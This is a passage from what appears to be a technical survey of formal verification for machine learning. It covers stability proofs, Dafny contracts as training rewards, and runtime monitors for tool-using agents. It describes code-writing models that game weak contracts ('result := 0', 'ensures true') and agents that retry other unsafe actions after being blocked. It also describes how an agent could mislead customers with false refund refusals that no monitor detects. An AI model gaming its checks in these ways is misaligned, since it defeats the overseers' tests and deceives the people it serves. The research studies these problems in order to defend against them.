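- For a random draw, choose any coupling and average over it.
- For two statements in a row, process the second one first.
- If the runs take different branches, the bound is infinite.
- For a loop, find an invariant, which is a quantity that one pass through the loop never increases on average.

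For stochastic gradient descent, the invariant is

|w₁ − w₂| + (2L/n) · (sum of the step sizes still to come)

One pass through the loop adds at most 2αₜL/n to the average distance and removes exactly 2αₜL/n from the invariant's second term. At the start the distance is 0, so the invariant equals 2L/n times the sum of all the step sizes. At the end no steps remain, so the invariant equals the average distance. With the numbers above, after 400 steps the average distance is at most 0.0008 and the second term is 0.0012. This proof gives the same bound as EpRHL but doesn't need EpRHL's rule for combining cases by their probabilities.

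The calculus gives upper bounds because exact distances can't be computed one statement at a time. Aguirre and colleagues show this with two coins, x and y. One run tosses x and then y, and the other tosses y and then x. Both end with two independent fair coins, so the distance between their output distributions is 0. But after the first tosses, x is fixed in one run and y in the other, so each second toss has to match a value already fixed in the other run. Under any coupling of the second tosses, both match with probability at most 1/2, so the step-by-step calculation gives a distance of 1/2.

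### Temporal-difference learning

Aguirre and colleagues apply the same calculus to TD(0), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state. It keeps a table V with one estimate per state. On each sweep through the table, it tries one action in every state i, observes a reward r and a next state j, and computes the new estimate

(1 − α) · V[i] + α · (r + γ · V[j])

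where α is the step size and γ is the discount factor.

The proof compares two runs that start from different tables, coupled so that they take the same actions, receive the same rewards and reach the same next states. The rewards cancel out when the new estimates are subtracted. If the two tables differ by at most D in any state, the new estimates differ by at most (1 − α)D + αγD, so each sweep multiplies the largest difference by at most k = 1 − α + αγ.

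For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, k is 0.99. If the tables differ by 10 at first, they differ by at most 0.066 on average after 500 sweeps. The first guess therefore has almost no effect eventually, whereas the possible effect of the differing example in gradient descent grows with training. The theorem doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. With a constant step size, they keep fluctuating as new random rewards arrive.

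### Several averages at once

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) extends pre-expectations for single runs, rather than pairs of runs, to compute which combinations of averages a strategy can achieve together.

In their example, a robot has to travel 5 units and has 5 units of time. A fast step covers 2 units and causes a breakdown with probability 0.3. A slow step covers 1 unit, with a breakdown probability of 0.05. No strategy is best for both the chance of reaching the goal and the average time left:

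| Strategy | Chance of reaching the goal | Average time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three slow steps, then a fast one | 0.857 | 1.29 |
| Fast, slow, fast | 0.665 | 2.64 |
| Three fast steps | 0.49 | 2.81 |

A robot can also choose its strategy at random at the start. Choosing the first with probability 0.4 and the second otherwise gives a success rate of about 0.74 and an average of 2.1 units left.

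Under both objectives, a robot that breaks down can still add to the score. The first counts a robot as reaching the goal even if it breaks down on the step that takes it there, which is why the first strategy ends with a fast step. This strategy reaches the goal more often than one with only slow steps, but 30 per cent of the robots that attempt the last step break down on it. The time objective also counts the time left after a breakdown. A robot that reaches the goal in three fast steps has 2 units left, so the average reaches 2.81 only because some robots break down early.

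### Machine-written proofs

Verscht and colleagues verified all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, with a language model helping to write the formal proofs. In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) automate more of this process for stochastic optimisation, which includes stochastic gradient descent. Their system of language-model agents turns a published algorithm, theorem and proof into Lean code.

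The system produced 490,693 lines for 33 algorithms, none containing "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Lean. It also found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources, including a textbook corollary that has a counterexample.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal theorem, but not that this theorem matches the published one. When a proof stalls, an agent can make it pass by changing the theorem. For example, one textbook algorithm requires gradient estimates that are correct on average at any fixed w. The proof needs them to be correct on average at the current w, which is random because it depends on earlier draws. The second condition follows from the first if each new draw is independent of the earlier ones, but the formal model has to include that independence. An agent could instead assume the second condition, and Lean would accept the proof.

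To prevent this, a separate agent called Judge compares each revision with the source and rejects those that add unsupported assumptions or weaken the theorem. In a test on 43 stalled proofs, the full system proposed 33 faithful repairs and one incorrect repair. Without Judge, it proposed 29 faithful and six incorrect ones. On two sets of tasks, human reviewers rated the system's output 6.3 and 6.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 and 5.0 for the best competing system.

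Wang and colleagues formalised convergence theorems, which typically bound how far an algorithm ends up from the best achievable value of its objective, or from a point where the gradient is zero. Stability is a separate property, since an algorithm that never changes its parameters is perfectly stable but doesn't converge. A guarantee of low loss on new examples therefore needs bounds on both the training loss and ε.

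## Preconditions and postconditions as a training reward for code-writing models

A specification can supply the reward for training a language model to write programs. The model writes a program, and a verifier tries to prove that it satisfies a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The model earns reward if the proof succeeds. Because the contract is both the bound on the program and the training target, the optimiser favours whatever program is easiest to prove.

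Much of this research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method states its precondition after `requires` and its postcondition after `ensures`. The verifier turns the program and its contract into proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver. If the program contains a loop, the programmer usually has to add a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. Dafny also requires a proof that every method finishes, so an endless loop can't satisfy a contract the way one did in Hoare's division example.

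### Training a model on Dafny tasks

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems that earlier researchers had translated into Dafny. Each task had a description in English, a contract and an empty method to fill in. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. The reward for a program was:

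- 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but didn't verify
- 0 otherwise

The check for cheating compared the contract with the original and rejected commands that switch the verifier off or make it assume what it should prove.

For each task, the model wrote eight programs. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one program verifies and the other seven only compile, the average is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.2976. The verified program gets (1 − 0.2125)/0.2976 = 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes the verified program more likely and the others less likely.

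The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. The thesis gives these averages as 2.2 and 58.1 per cent, but a program earns 0.1 just for compiling, so they aren't the percentages of programs that verified. If every unverified program compiled, a reward of 0.581 would mean that 53.4 per cent verified. By the end of training, the validation reward had fallen to 0.539 while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

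### Exploited contracts

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks, logged throughout the training run. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`.

The task's name and inputs match a competition problem about packing n cowbells into k boxes of equal size, with at most two in each box. The program should return the smallest box size that works. For two boxes and cowbells of sizes 3, 5 and 7, the answer is 8, which comes from putting 3 and 5 together, but the model's program returns 0.

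The verifier was right to accept this program, since zero is always non-negative, but the contract was too weak. A contract that matched the problem would require that the cowbells fit into boxes of the returned size and not into any smaller ones. The check for cheating found nothing because the model had not changed the contract.

GRPO makes such a contract worse than useless. Suppose seven of the eight programs try to solve the packing problem but fail on a loop invariant, while the eighth returns 0 and passes. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so training teaches the model to return 0 instead of trying to solve the problem.

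Another logged task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract defined a function that computes a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value. The model wrote a program that called the function. The program is correct for every input and would satisfy a user, but the model earned full reward without working out the formula.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from weak contracts. Over training, the verified answers to the logged tasks became very short, often a single call or constant, and settled into fixed templates.

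### Results on filtered tasks

Tan next had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how well the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution it revealed, and how hard the task was. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS.

On the filtered tasks, the average validation reward for a single attempt rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A model would also score 0.097 if 97 per cent of its programs compiled and none verified.

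Filtering made the reward more accurate but left GRPO with less training signal. If all eight programs for a task earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that task. When each program succeeds with probability p, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99 per cent for p = 0.5 but only 8 per cent for p = 0.01. Tasks with weak contracts tend to have a high p, so a model can learn from them early in training.

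Tan's last experiment used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and allowed up to four attempts per task. After each failure, the model received the verifier's error messages. Success on the first attempt gave a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. The share of validation tasks that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. Tan summarises this as an improvement from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but the 9.7 is the smaller model's average reward for one attempt, so the two figures differ in model, attempt limit and measure.

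The error messages seem to have helped little with repairs. Of 90 logged validation runs that ended in a verified program, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In the training logs, the model went on to submit empty or nearly empty programs in about half of the runs where the first attempt failed.

### Soundness and completeness of a contract

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "too weak" in terms of input-output pairs. It treats a program as the set of pairs it can produce, and a contract as the set it admits. A contract is sound for a program if it admits every pair the program produces. It is complete if the program produces every pair the contract admits.

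For a sorting program, one possible contract is "the output is sorted". Another adds "and is a permutation of the input", meaning that the output has the same elements in some order. For the input 3, 1, 2, they judge possible outputs as follows:

| Output | Sorted | Sorted and a permutation of the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | admitted | admitted |
| empty list | admitted | rejected |
| 7, 8 | admitted | rejected |
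| 3, 1, 2 | rejected | rejected |

Both contracts are sound for a correct sorting program, but only the longer one is complete. A verifier checks only soundness, so if the contract requires only sorted output, the verifier also accepts a program that always returns the empty list.

Like a Hoare triple, a contract allows any output for inputs outside its precondition, so one with the precondition `false` admits every pair.

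Both definitions compare a contract with what the program actually does, even if that isn't what its users want. For example, a program might sort patients by age and happen to leave patients of the same age in order of arrival. The permutation contract is then incomplete, because it also allows those patients to appear in reverse order. Completing it would make arrival order a requirement, even though the program only preserves that order by accident. Similarly, if the program has a bug, a sound and complete contract requires the buggy behaviour.

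### Contracts written by the model

Completeness matters most when the model writes the contract itself. In two projects, the program is fixed and the model adds the contract and the loop invariants. If verification is the only reward, the easiest way to earn it is to write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was rewarded only for programs that compiled and verified, the share of verified programs rose but the contracts got weaker. The model left out clauses it couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones.

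They therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract, which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written in advance. The verifier tests this with two implications:

1. The reference precondition implies the new precondition, so the new contract covers at least the same inputs.
2. For inputs that satisfy the reference precondition, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition, so the new contract promises at least as much.

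Suppose the reference requires a non-empty list and guarantees sorted output. A contract that accepts any list and guarantees a sorted permutation of it passes both tests. A contract that accepts only single-element lists fails the first test, and one that guarantees only an output of the right length fails the second.

Yan and colleagues tested the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 300 programs that each chain several functions together. Reinforcement learning raised the share of verified programs from 8.3 to 14.0 per cent. The share with a contract at least as strong as the reference contract rose from 4.7 to 7.7 per cent, a relative gain of 63.8 per cent.

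This reward stops growing once the model matches the reference, so a weak reference sets a low target. SpecRL replaces the comparison with tests. A language model proposes inputs, the existing program runs on them, and the language model then changes the outputs to plausible wrong values. A good contract should reject these altered input-output pairs.

One example is a program that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the wrong output is 99. One contract has the precondition that the array is non-empty and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so its completeness score is 0.25. A second contract drops the precondition and also requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of its elements. It rejects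 14 and 100 as well, so it scores 0.75.

The total reward is 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying and up to 0.50 for completeness. The two contracts above earn 0.625 and 0.875. By this formula, `ensures true` would earn 0.5, while a serious contract that the verifier can't prove earns only 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to trivial contracts such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. A contract whose only postcondition is that the result is at least −1 also rejects none of the four tests, but it still earns 0.5 if the filter for trivial contracts misses it.

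Another program searches a list for a name and sets `found` to true or false. Its reference contract requires only that the name be in the list if `found` is true. A program that always sets `found` to false would satisfy this contract, which rejects only two of eight altered outputs. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's added the condition that `found` must be true if the first item matches. The resulting contract rejects only five of the eight, but it is already stronger than the reference, so strengthening it further would not increase the reward. The SpecRL model's contract requires `found` to be true exactly when the name is in the list, and it rejects all eight.

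Huang and colleagues compared the methods on 232 long programs, using a 7-billion-parameter model with eight tries per program:

| Training | Programs verified | Altered outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Then reward for matching the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Then reward from tests | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The paper's headline gains of about 50 and 26 per cent are relative to the first row. The last column must include contracts that the verifier didn't prove, because in every row it exceeds the share of verified programs.

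The reward needs the verifier as well as the tests, because a contract that forbids every output also rejects every wrong one. A model rewarded only for rejections can therefore score well with contracts that its programs don't satisfy. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification step from the reward for a smaller model, its contracts rejected about a third more altered outputs, but fewer of its programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

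### Fixed contracts and partial credit

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, returned to the task of writing programs for a given contract. Their model had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages and revise the program. Because successes were scarce, they gave credit for each part of a proof.

Before the model starts, the system counts the obligations of each kind that the task requires. Postconditions have weight 1, and safety conditions, such as staying within an array's bounds, have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety conditions, and a program fails only one postcondition. The program's partial credit is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.78. Because the counts are fixed, the model can't raise its credit by adding easy obligations of its own, such as the loop invariant `true`.

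An audit then compares the contract with the original and looks for steps that the program assumes without proof. Its findings outweigh the verifier's result:

| Submission | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full proof with the contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

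On code-writing tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, a 35-billion-parameter model verified 66.1 per cent of held-out tasks before training and 93.5 per cent after. The same training with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else reached 71.0 per cent. The gap between the two rewards was much smaller, 76.7 against 75.2 per cent, when the model only had to add proof annotations to a correct program. For each figure, Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat high.

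The audit stops the model from changing the contract, but it doesn't help if the contract was weak from the start. On Cowbell Packing, the program `result := 0` would get the top score because it leaves the contract unchanged, adds no assumptions and passes every proof check.

Another experiment tested how well a proof about a small program predicts a working repair in real software. Each task paired a bug report from a real Python project with a contract for a small Python program that models the behaviour the fix should produce. The model had to write the small program, prove that it met its contract, and repair the project. Hidden tests then checked the repair. Before training, the model verified 76.1 per cent of the small programs but passed the hidden tests on only 59.6 per cent of the reports, so on at least 16.5 per cent of them it had a valid proof and a failed repair. Training raised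 the two figures to 88.1 and 72.5 per cent. The training reward included the hidden tests for the training tasks, so the proofs alone don't account for the better repairs.

### Without a reference program

Each of these remedies relies on something people already trust. Re:Form needs a program and a reference contract, SpecRL needs a program to run, and Ma and colleagues need a contract that describes what its users want. Someone who asks a model for new software may have only a description in English.

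If the model writes both the program and the contract, it can satisfy the definitions above without doing the task. Asked for a sorting program, it could write one that always returns the empty list, with the contract "the output is empty". That contract is sound and complete for that program. SpecRL's tests wouldn't catch the problem, because their expected answers come from running the program. For the input 3, 1, 2, the expected answer would be the empty list, and the contract would earn credit for rejecting the correctly sorted list 1, 2, 3.

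Tan's filter still works here because it compares the contract with the English description, but it depends on a language model's judgement. Tan applied it once, before training, so the model being trained could not influence the ratings. If the ratings became part of the reward, training would favour contracts that the judge overrates.

The person who wants the software could also supply a few inputs with their correct outputs. These examples can replace the program in SpecRL's method, and the contract should then accept each correct output and reject altered ones. A model given the examples could write a contract that covers only them, such as "if the input is 3, 1, 2, the output is 1, 2, 3", so some examples would have to be withheld from it. Examples are also hard to produce for problems whose answers are hard to work out by hand.

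Yan and colleagues propose deriving one contract from the description and another, independently, from the program, then having the verifier check that the two are equivalent. Their experiments cover only contracts derived from programs. The comparison would expose the program that returns the empty list if the contract from the description is right. Requiring full equivalence would also reject the program that sorts patients by age if its contract fixed the order of patients of the same age and the description didn't mention that order. The verifier would need to check only that the program's contract implies the one from the description. But if the model that translates the description is also trained to make this check succeed, the easiest way to do so is again to produce `ensures true`, which every contract implies.

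## Contracts, temporal rules and probabilities for a tool-using language model

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing its name and arguments. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result. A verifier can check a program before anyone runs it, but this is harder for an agent, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Researchers therefore check agents while they run.

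Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service and gives it four tools. `find_customer` returns the customer number for an email address, `get_order` returns an order's details, `refund` pays money back, and `transfer` passes the conversation to a person. One conversation might produce this trace:

1. find_customer(ana@example.com) returns customer 17.
2. get_order(502) returns an order for 80 euros by customer 17.
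3. refund(502, 80 euros, original card) returns a receipt.

The shop could limit the agent with a contract on each call, a rule about the sequence of calls, or a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### A contract on each call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare triple whose conditions refer to a table of trusted facts, such as "customer = 17". The table starts with facts taken from the user's request, and after that only tool results that pass their check can change it. A contract for `refund` would therefore have to distinguish a customer number that a tool returned from one that the customer claimed.

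When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves up to ten candidate tools and ranks them by relevance.
2. It removes every tool whose precondition is false and rescales the remaining scores.
3. It fills in the arguments of the chosen tool and runs it.
4. It tests the postcondition on the result. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the table. If not, ToolGate discards the result and tries another candidate.

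Suppose the scores are 0.6 for `refund`, 0.3 for `find_customer` and 0.1 for `transfer`, but nobody has identified the customer yet. ToolGate removes `refund`, and the other two scores become 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool has run, which is too late for a refund. It can discard a nonsensical web search result without harm, but a refund has already moved the money. If the refund tool's response lacks a required field, such as the receipt number, ToolGate leaves the refund out of its table and tries the next tool, which might pay the customer again.

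Limits on irreversible actions therefore belong in the precondition. But in the published algorithm, ToolGate tests the precondition before it fills in the arguments, so the test can't compare a refund amount with the order price. The implementation may test more, because Liu and colleagues report that precondition checks also caught invented argument values.

The ToolGate experiments measured whether agents finished tasks. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate solved 45.45 per cent of the tasks on managing code repositories and 90 per cent of those on financial analysis. The best competing method solved 39.39 and 85 per cent. These categories have only 33 and 40 tasks, so the lead is two tasks in each.

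ToolGate rejected 29.4 per cent of calls on this benchmark, 17.6 per cent before the tool ran and 11.8 per cent afterwards. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate over three categories was 57.0 per cent with both preconditions and postconditions, 52.5 without preconditions, 46.2 without postconditions and 37.6 without either. The contracts evidently helped the agents finish tasks, but these figures don't measure harmful calls.

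### A rule about the sequence of calls

In linear temporal logic (LTL), "authenticate before any refund" becomes

(¬refund U auth) ∨ G ¬refund

The second half covers conversations without a refund, in which the agent may never need to authenticate anyone. The formula uses only yes-or-no labels, so it also accepts a trace in which the agent authenticates customer 17 and then refunds customer 21's order.

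*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rule language can compare values. For example, one rule allows an agent to read an order only after a customer lookup has succeeded and returned the owner of that order. Agent-C can query the shop's records to identify the owner.

Each time the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. Suppose call 1 was a lookup that returned customer 17, and the model now proposes to read order 733, which belongs to customer 21. With only one earlier call, the rule reduces to

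(call 1 is a customer lookup) ∧ (result of call 1 = owner of order 733)

The trace and the shop's records show that the result is 17 and the owner is 21. The solver finds that these facts contradict the rule, so Agent-C rejects the call before it runs. With five earlier calls, the rule would become five such conditions joined by "or".

Agent-C then has the model generate an alternative. If Agent-C has access to the model's weights, it can go back to the argument that caused the problem and regenerate the call from there. With a closed commercial model, it has to request the whole call again. Agent-C stops when it gets a compliant call or reaches a limit on retries.

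Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. In this table, utility is the share of tasks the agent completed while following the policy.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

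Agent-C's developers measured the 100 per cent conformance themselves, on benchmarks they chose. The design should produce this result if the rules, the records and the solver are all correct, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a rule. An agent that never called a tool would also conform fully. The gain in utility is therefore more informative, and it was larger for a weaker model. On the retail tasks, the utility of the open model Qwen3-32B rose from 25.52 to 53.31 per cent.

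*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and tools for agents. VIGIL translates a skill's written rules into formulas and the agent's calls into events with named arguments and results. It then queries a solver once for each decision. If the pending call contradicts the rules, the solver identifies the conflicting conditions. VIGIL then blocks the call and reports which earlier events were involved, and the software running the agent can undo some steps, make a new plan or ask a person.

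On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. A smaller share of its alarms would be correct in a shop where violations are rare. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of under 10 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations break a rule and VIGIL wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would then raise about 96 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

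ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), compiles each rule into an automaton in advance. Checking a call during the conversation then requires no solver, only evaluating some predicates and moving to the next automaton state. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found it competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and its delay per call was orders of magnitude shorter.

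A contract in ContrAgent consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee by the agent, both written in LTL for finite traces. For refunds, the assumption might be that the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that every refund has prior approval and stays within a limit. The predicates can also use counters, so a contract can limit the total refunded as well as the size of each refund. With only a cap of 100 euros per refund, the agent could still make ten refunds of 100 euros each.

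ContrAgent blocks an action if it would make the assumption or the guarantee impossible to satisfy. Blocking actions that break the assumption stops the agent from satisfying the contract that way, a shortcut some synthesised controllers take. But, as with shields, blocking can't enforce a liveness rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation". A confirmation could still come at any point until the conversation ends, and by then ContrAgent can only record the failure.

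### A limit on the probability of an unsafe state

The solvers and automata above wait until a proposed call would break a rule. ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, instead estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, tested it on household and driving agents, not on customer service, but the calculation for a shop would be the same:

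1. Record runs of the agent and reduce each state to a few predicates, such as "refund requested" and "approval given".
2. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into a Markov chain.
3. Use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability, from each state, that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.
4. During a conversation, look up the current state and intervene if this probability is below a threshold θ.

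ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that such transitions don't get probability zero when they are missing from the recordings. If a state has n visits and k possible successors, a successor seen m times gets probability (m + 1)/(n + k).

Suppose the recordings contain 18 visits to the state "refund requested, approval missing". The agent obtained approval 12 times, ended the conversation without a refund 5 times, and paid without approval once. The estimated probabilities are 13/21, 6/21 and 2/21. If the first two outcomes lead to no further risk, the probability of staying safe is 19/21, or about 0.905. ProbGuard would let the agent continue at θ = 0.9 but intervene at θ = 0.95.

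The intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, which the model is free to ignore. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared both on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
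| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but at least 87 per cent of runs were neither unsafe nor complete. Stopping every agent immediately would have prevented all unsafe runs. The warning looks like the better compromise, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed ones.

The driving tests, which used the Apollo driving software instead of a language model, show a similar trade-off. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test there.

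The probabilities are rough estimates. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, but by their own analysis, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 to estimate the household agents' true probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. A threshold of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee a 90 per cent chance of staying safe. As with conformal prediction, retraining the agent would require new recordings.

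### From a written policy to a formula

A shop's policy is usually written in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate it into formulas. A language model can do this, but a well-formed formula may still have the wrong meaning. The three formulas below are all plausible translations of "authenticate before any refund", and the table gives their verdicts on three short conversations.

| Formula | Authentication, then refund | Refund, then authentication | Neither |
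| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(refund → F auth) | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| ¬refund U auth | satisfied | violated | violated |
| (¬refund U auth) ∨ G ¬refund | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The first formula requires authentication after the refund, so it blocks nothing the shop wanted to block. The second is wrong only for customers who want neither, such as those asking about opening hours. A solver would enforce any of the three formulas equally well.

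In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing limits on agents, and they consider translation the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language that describes planning problems through starting facts, goals and the effects of actions. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations were equivalent to the reference answer. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent.

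These figures apply only indirectly to a refund policy, because PDDL problems describe tasks to accomplish rather than forbidden sequences, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues cite results between 44.4 and 86.11 per cent, depending on how the system resolves ambiguous wording. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules.

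Even experts can lose details when they translate a policy into a formal rule. One τ-bench policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. For the gift card option, Agent-C's rule checks only that the payment method's name contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. The refund tool may check these conditions itself, in which case the omission does no harm.

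### When blocking leaves the task undone

A correct rule can block an agent's unsafe actions without getting the customer's task done. In a study by Sah and colleagues, described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions that two small open models attempted on τ-bench. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they tended to try other unsafe actions instead of finding a permitted way to finish.

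Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between 94 and 5 per cent. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor blocks each independently with probability 0.94, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. Blocking all ten would make the conversation safe but would not get the customer the refund.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that blocking single actions isn't enough, and recommend measuring how many tasks an agent completes both safely and correctly. They also compare the result to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The comparison is loose because the review doesn't describe any training against the monitor, only agents that kept pursuing their task after a refusal. Training that rewarded finished tasks could make this behaviour more common if some unsafe actions still got past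 the monitor.

On the same benchmark, by contrast, utility rose when Agent-C enforced the rules. The models were larger, and Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. None of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed compares the two approaches with the same models and rules, so it is hard to say which difference matters more.

The review rates the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels from High to Very Low. No claim reached High. Two were rated Moderate:

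- No agent scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark, which tested 16 agents in 2024.
- Language models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90 per cent of the time.

The other seven were rated Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the 24.8 to 34.2 per cent for translation, the 100 per cent conformance of Agent-C and similar systems, ProbGuard's early warnings, and the result on blocked actions. Most of these rest on a single study in a narrow setting, and no independent group has replicated any of the nine across several sites.

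One person selected the review's studies, and a later check by three of its authors found 11 relevant papers that it had missed. The agent monitored by ProbGuard completed 47.74 per cent of its tasks, but the review gives the figure as 80.4 per cent, which is the monitored agent's completion rate as a share of the unmonitored agent's.

### Messages that mislead a customer

The predicates in these systems mostly describe tool names, arguments, results and stored records. Li and colleagues state that VIGIL cannot observe anything an agent does without a visible tool call. This includes much of what a customer-service agent tells the customer.

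Suppose a customer asks for a refund within the permitted period, and the agent falsely replies that the deadline has passed. The agent makes no refund call, so ToolGate has no contract to test. The authentication rule holds because there was no refund. ProbGuard computes a low risk because its unsafe state is an unapproved payment. If the shop trains the agent to spend less on refunds, subject to these three limits, such false replies would raise the agent's score without breaking any of the limits.

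ContrAgent has a predicate that tests whether a message from the model matches a pattern. A shop could use it to forbid a particular phrase, but the same false claim can be worded in many ways. The phrase "the deadline has passed" is also true for some orders and false for others, so a pattern match alone can't determine whether the message is misleading.

A second language model could supply the predicate "misleading" by judging each message. The rule would then cover only the messages that the judge recognises as misleading, as with the second network that recognised stop signs. Training the agent to pass the judge would also favour false messages that the judge accepts.

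The shop can avoid using a judge for some statements by turning them into tool calls. For example, it could add a tool `refuse_refund(order, reason)` that sends the customer a fixed text, and use an ordinary contract to check the precondition that the stored order date supports the reason. The shop would also have to stop the agent from refusing refunds in its own words, which again requires a pattern or a judge to recognise such refusals in free text.

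## What each language can and cannot state, compared

The shop's agent needed a contract on each call, a rule about the order of calls and a limit on risk, and no single language supplied all three. The hospital delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose the hospital requires the following:

1. The robot never enters the restricted ward.
2. It returns to its charger within ten minutes of leaving.
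3. It collides with someone on at most one trip in a thousand.
4. It treats patients who differ only in name alike.

A trip starts when the robot leaves the charger and ends when it gets back. The robot chooses an action every ten seconds, so ten minutes is 60 steps.

### One requirement in five languages

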